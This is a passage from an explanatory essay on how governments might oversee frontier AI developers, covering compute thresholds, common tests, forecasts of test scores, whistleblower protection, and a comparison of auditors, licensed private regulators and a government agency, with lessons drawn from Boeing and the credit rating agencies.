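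A floor needs a simple measure of size that firms cannot easily manipulate. Banks have total exposure, and AI laws use the number of computing operations in training. But that measure loses its meaning as methods improve. Salvador cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, a developer could match the performance of a model at California's threshold with:

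10²⁶ / 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, they will have to supervise many more developers.

Bank capital absorbs losses from any cause, including risks nobody foresaw, whereas an AI protection such as a filter on dangerous requests works only against the danger it was designed for. Insurance is closer to capital, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require their frontier AI suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. But insurance pays after the damage is done, and a large enough disaster could exceed any policy.

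Officials could compare developers by giving them all a common test, as the Basel Committee compared banks using hypothetical portfolios. Each company would run the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same rules for counting cheating. Officials would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them often, because Salvador notes that models outgrow virtually all AI benchmarks within a few years. A common test can also lead everyone to miss the same danger. The four-second assumption behind MCAS, for example, came from FAA guidance, not from Boeing alone. A common standard should therefore leave testers free to look for other dangers.

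Penalties for wrong forecasts only work if developers make forecasts that can be proved wrong. In Salvador's plan, a developer predicts its model's test scores at several stages of training, with margins of error. If the model does much better than predicted, officials can demand stronger security or pause the training. A developer that overestimates the scores has to pay for protections it doesn't need, so developers have a reason to predict accurately.

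Officials could do the same with misbehaviour. OpenAI found 34 serious flags in its simulation of Astra. If it had forecast that number and monitors then found 70 in the same number of real tasks, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Someone other than the developer would have to count the flags. A penalty can also discourage candour, as Anthropic's old threshold did, and it comes too late for the rare disasters that matter most.

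Protecting staff who report problems would cost little money, and it might uncover problems that tests cannot. Volkswagen's deception came out through an employee. Salvador considers whistleblowers particularly useful for exposing a developer that secretly uses an unapproved model internally, where no outside tester would see it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about safety concerns. Such a right needs limits, because a report could expose trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. It also needs an office that acts on reports more promptly than the FAA acted on complaints of interference at Boeing.

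### Auditors, private regulators or a government agency

People who draw lessons for AI from aviation and finance disagree about who should check the developers. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with deep access to company secrets. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes government-licensed private regulators that would compete for developers' business. Salvador proposes a government agency that would approve models much as the FAA approves aircraft.

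| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Who sets the standard | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Independent auditors | Laws, industry practice and the developer's own policies | Nobody directly |
| Clark and Hadfield | A licensed private regulator that the developer chooses | Government sets the required outcomes | The private regulator |
| Salvador | A government agency | The agency, in consultation with the developer | The agency |

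Brundage and colleagues argue that with auditors, the public would not have to rely on developers' own word or on governments to supply all the expertise. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, and report one of four levels of assurance. The first level matches the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. But the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, so for now an auditor would still have to take some of what a developer says on trust, as the FAA did with Boeing.

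In Clark and Hadfield's plan, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer has to hire one but can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and any that let their standards fall can lose their licences. The government then has to supervise perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield was affiliated with it, and their paper suggested that OpenAI's own safety team could become such a regulator, so they had a stake in the idea.

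Clark and Hadfield's most hopeful example is a programme in which medical device manufacturers hire one approved auditor, whose report regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept. Officials watch some audits to check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This shows that such a market can grow quickly, though Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that it was too early to say whether the programme worked.

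Frontier AI fits Clark and Hadfield's plan poorly in two respects. Governments can count road accidents, but they cannot yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to set a target for it. Clark and Hadfield also warned that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing some of them.

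Salvador sees the small number of frontier developers as an advantage because one agency could examine each model closely. Under his plan, a developer would need permission to start training any model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. During training, the developer and the agency would agree on safety requirements and tests, and the agency would check the results before allowing release. He expects developers to avoid cheating because they need frequent approvals for new models, and he notes that Boeing needed new approvals less often.

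Salvador cites American aviation's safety record to support his choice of model, but that record excludes the 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. His plan would also create the same shortages that led the FAA to delegate. He suggests that the AI agency could save staff by letting more trusted developers do much of the testing. The agency might therefore end up delegating work as the FAA does, but with less experience supervising it.

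### Who pays the auditor

One objection to private auditors is that the companies they examine pay them. Credit rating agencies are the standard example of this problem. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. Clark and Hadfield recount that Enron kept high ratings right up to its bankruptcy in 2001, and that in 2008 the agencies abruptly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk. They also cite evidence that after errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, it recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

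Clark and Hadfield blame the credit-rating agencies' failures more on poor supervision than on the agencies being paid by the issuers they rated. The Securities and Exchange Commission had shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating how agencies reached their ratings. Two agencies dominated the market, and so many financial rules relied on their ratings that a threat to remove either agency was hard to believe. Medical-device auditors are also paid by the firms they inspect, but officials check their work and can withdraw their authorization. Unlike the members of Boeing's unit, outside auditors also don't report to the company's managers.

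This reply is weaker for frontier AI because an auditor would have few possible clients. In August 2018 the medical-device programme had 14 auditing organizations for its 2,711 manufacturers, or about 194 each. If all manufacturers paid the same, losing one would have cost an auditor about 0.5 percent of its programme income. An AI auditor with five equal clients would lose 20 percent if it angered one and that client left.

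Brundage and colleagues accept that it is a problem for developers to pay their own auditors. They call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of just checking the developer's. These rules would help, but an auditor that depended on a few companies would still have a reason to please them.

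Separating who pays the auditors from who chooses them would deal with that more directly. Developers could pay a fee set by law, and a public body could assign the auditors. Salvador reports that the US Food and Drug Administration already gets slightly more than half of its medical product safety budget from industry fees, and warns that such fees can create a risk of regulatory capture. The assigned auditors would still need staff who understood frontier models, and many of those people would have worked for the developers or hope to.

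Developers could also strengthen their internal audit teams, which report to the board and can see more of the company's confidential information. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, with access to the most sensitive material limited to those who need it. They acknowledge that this raises more doubts about independence than fully external audits do. The arrangement would give the board better information, but the public would still depend on the company to disclose what its auditors found.
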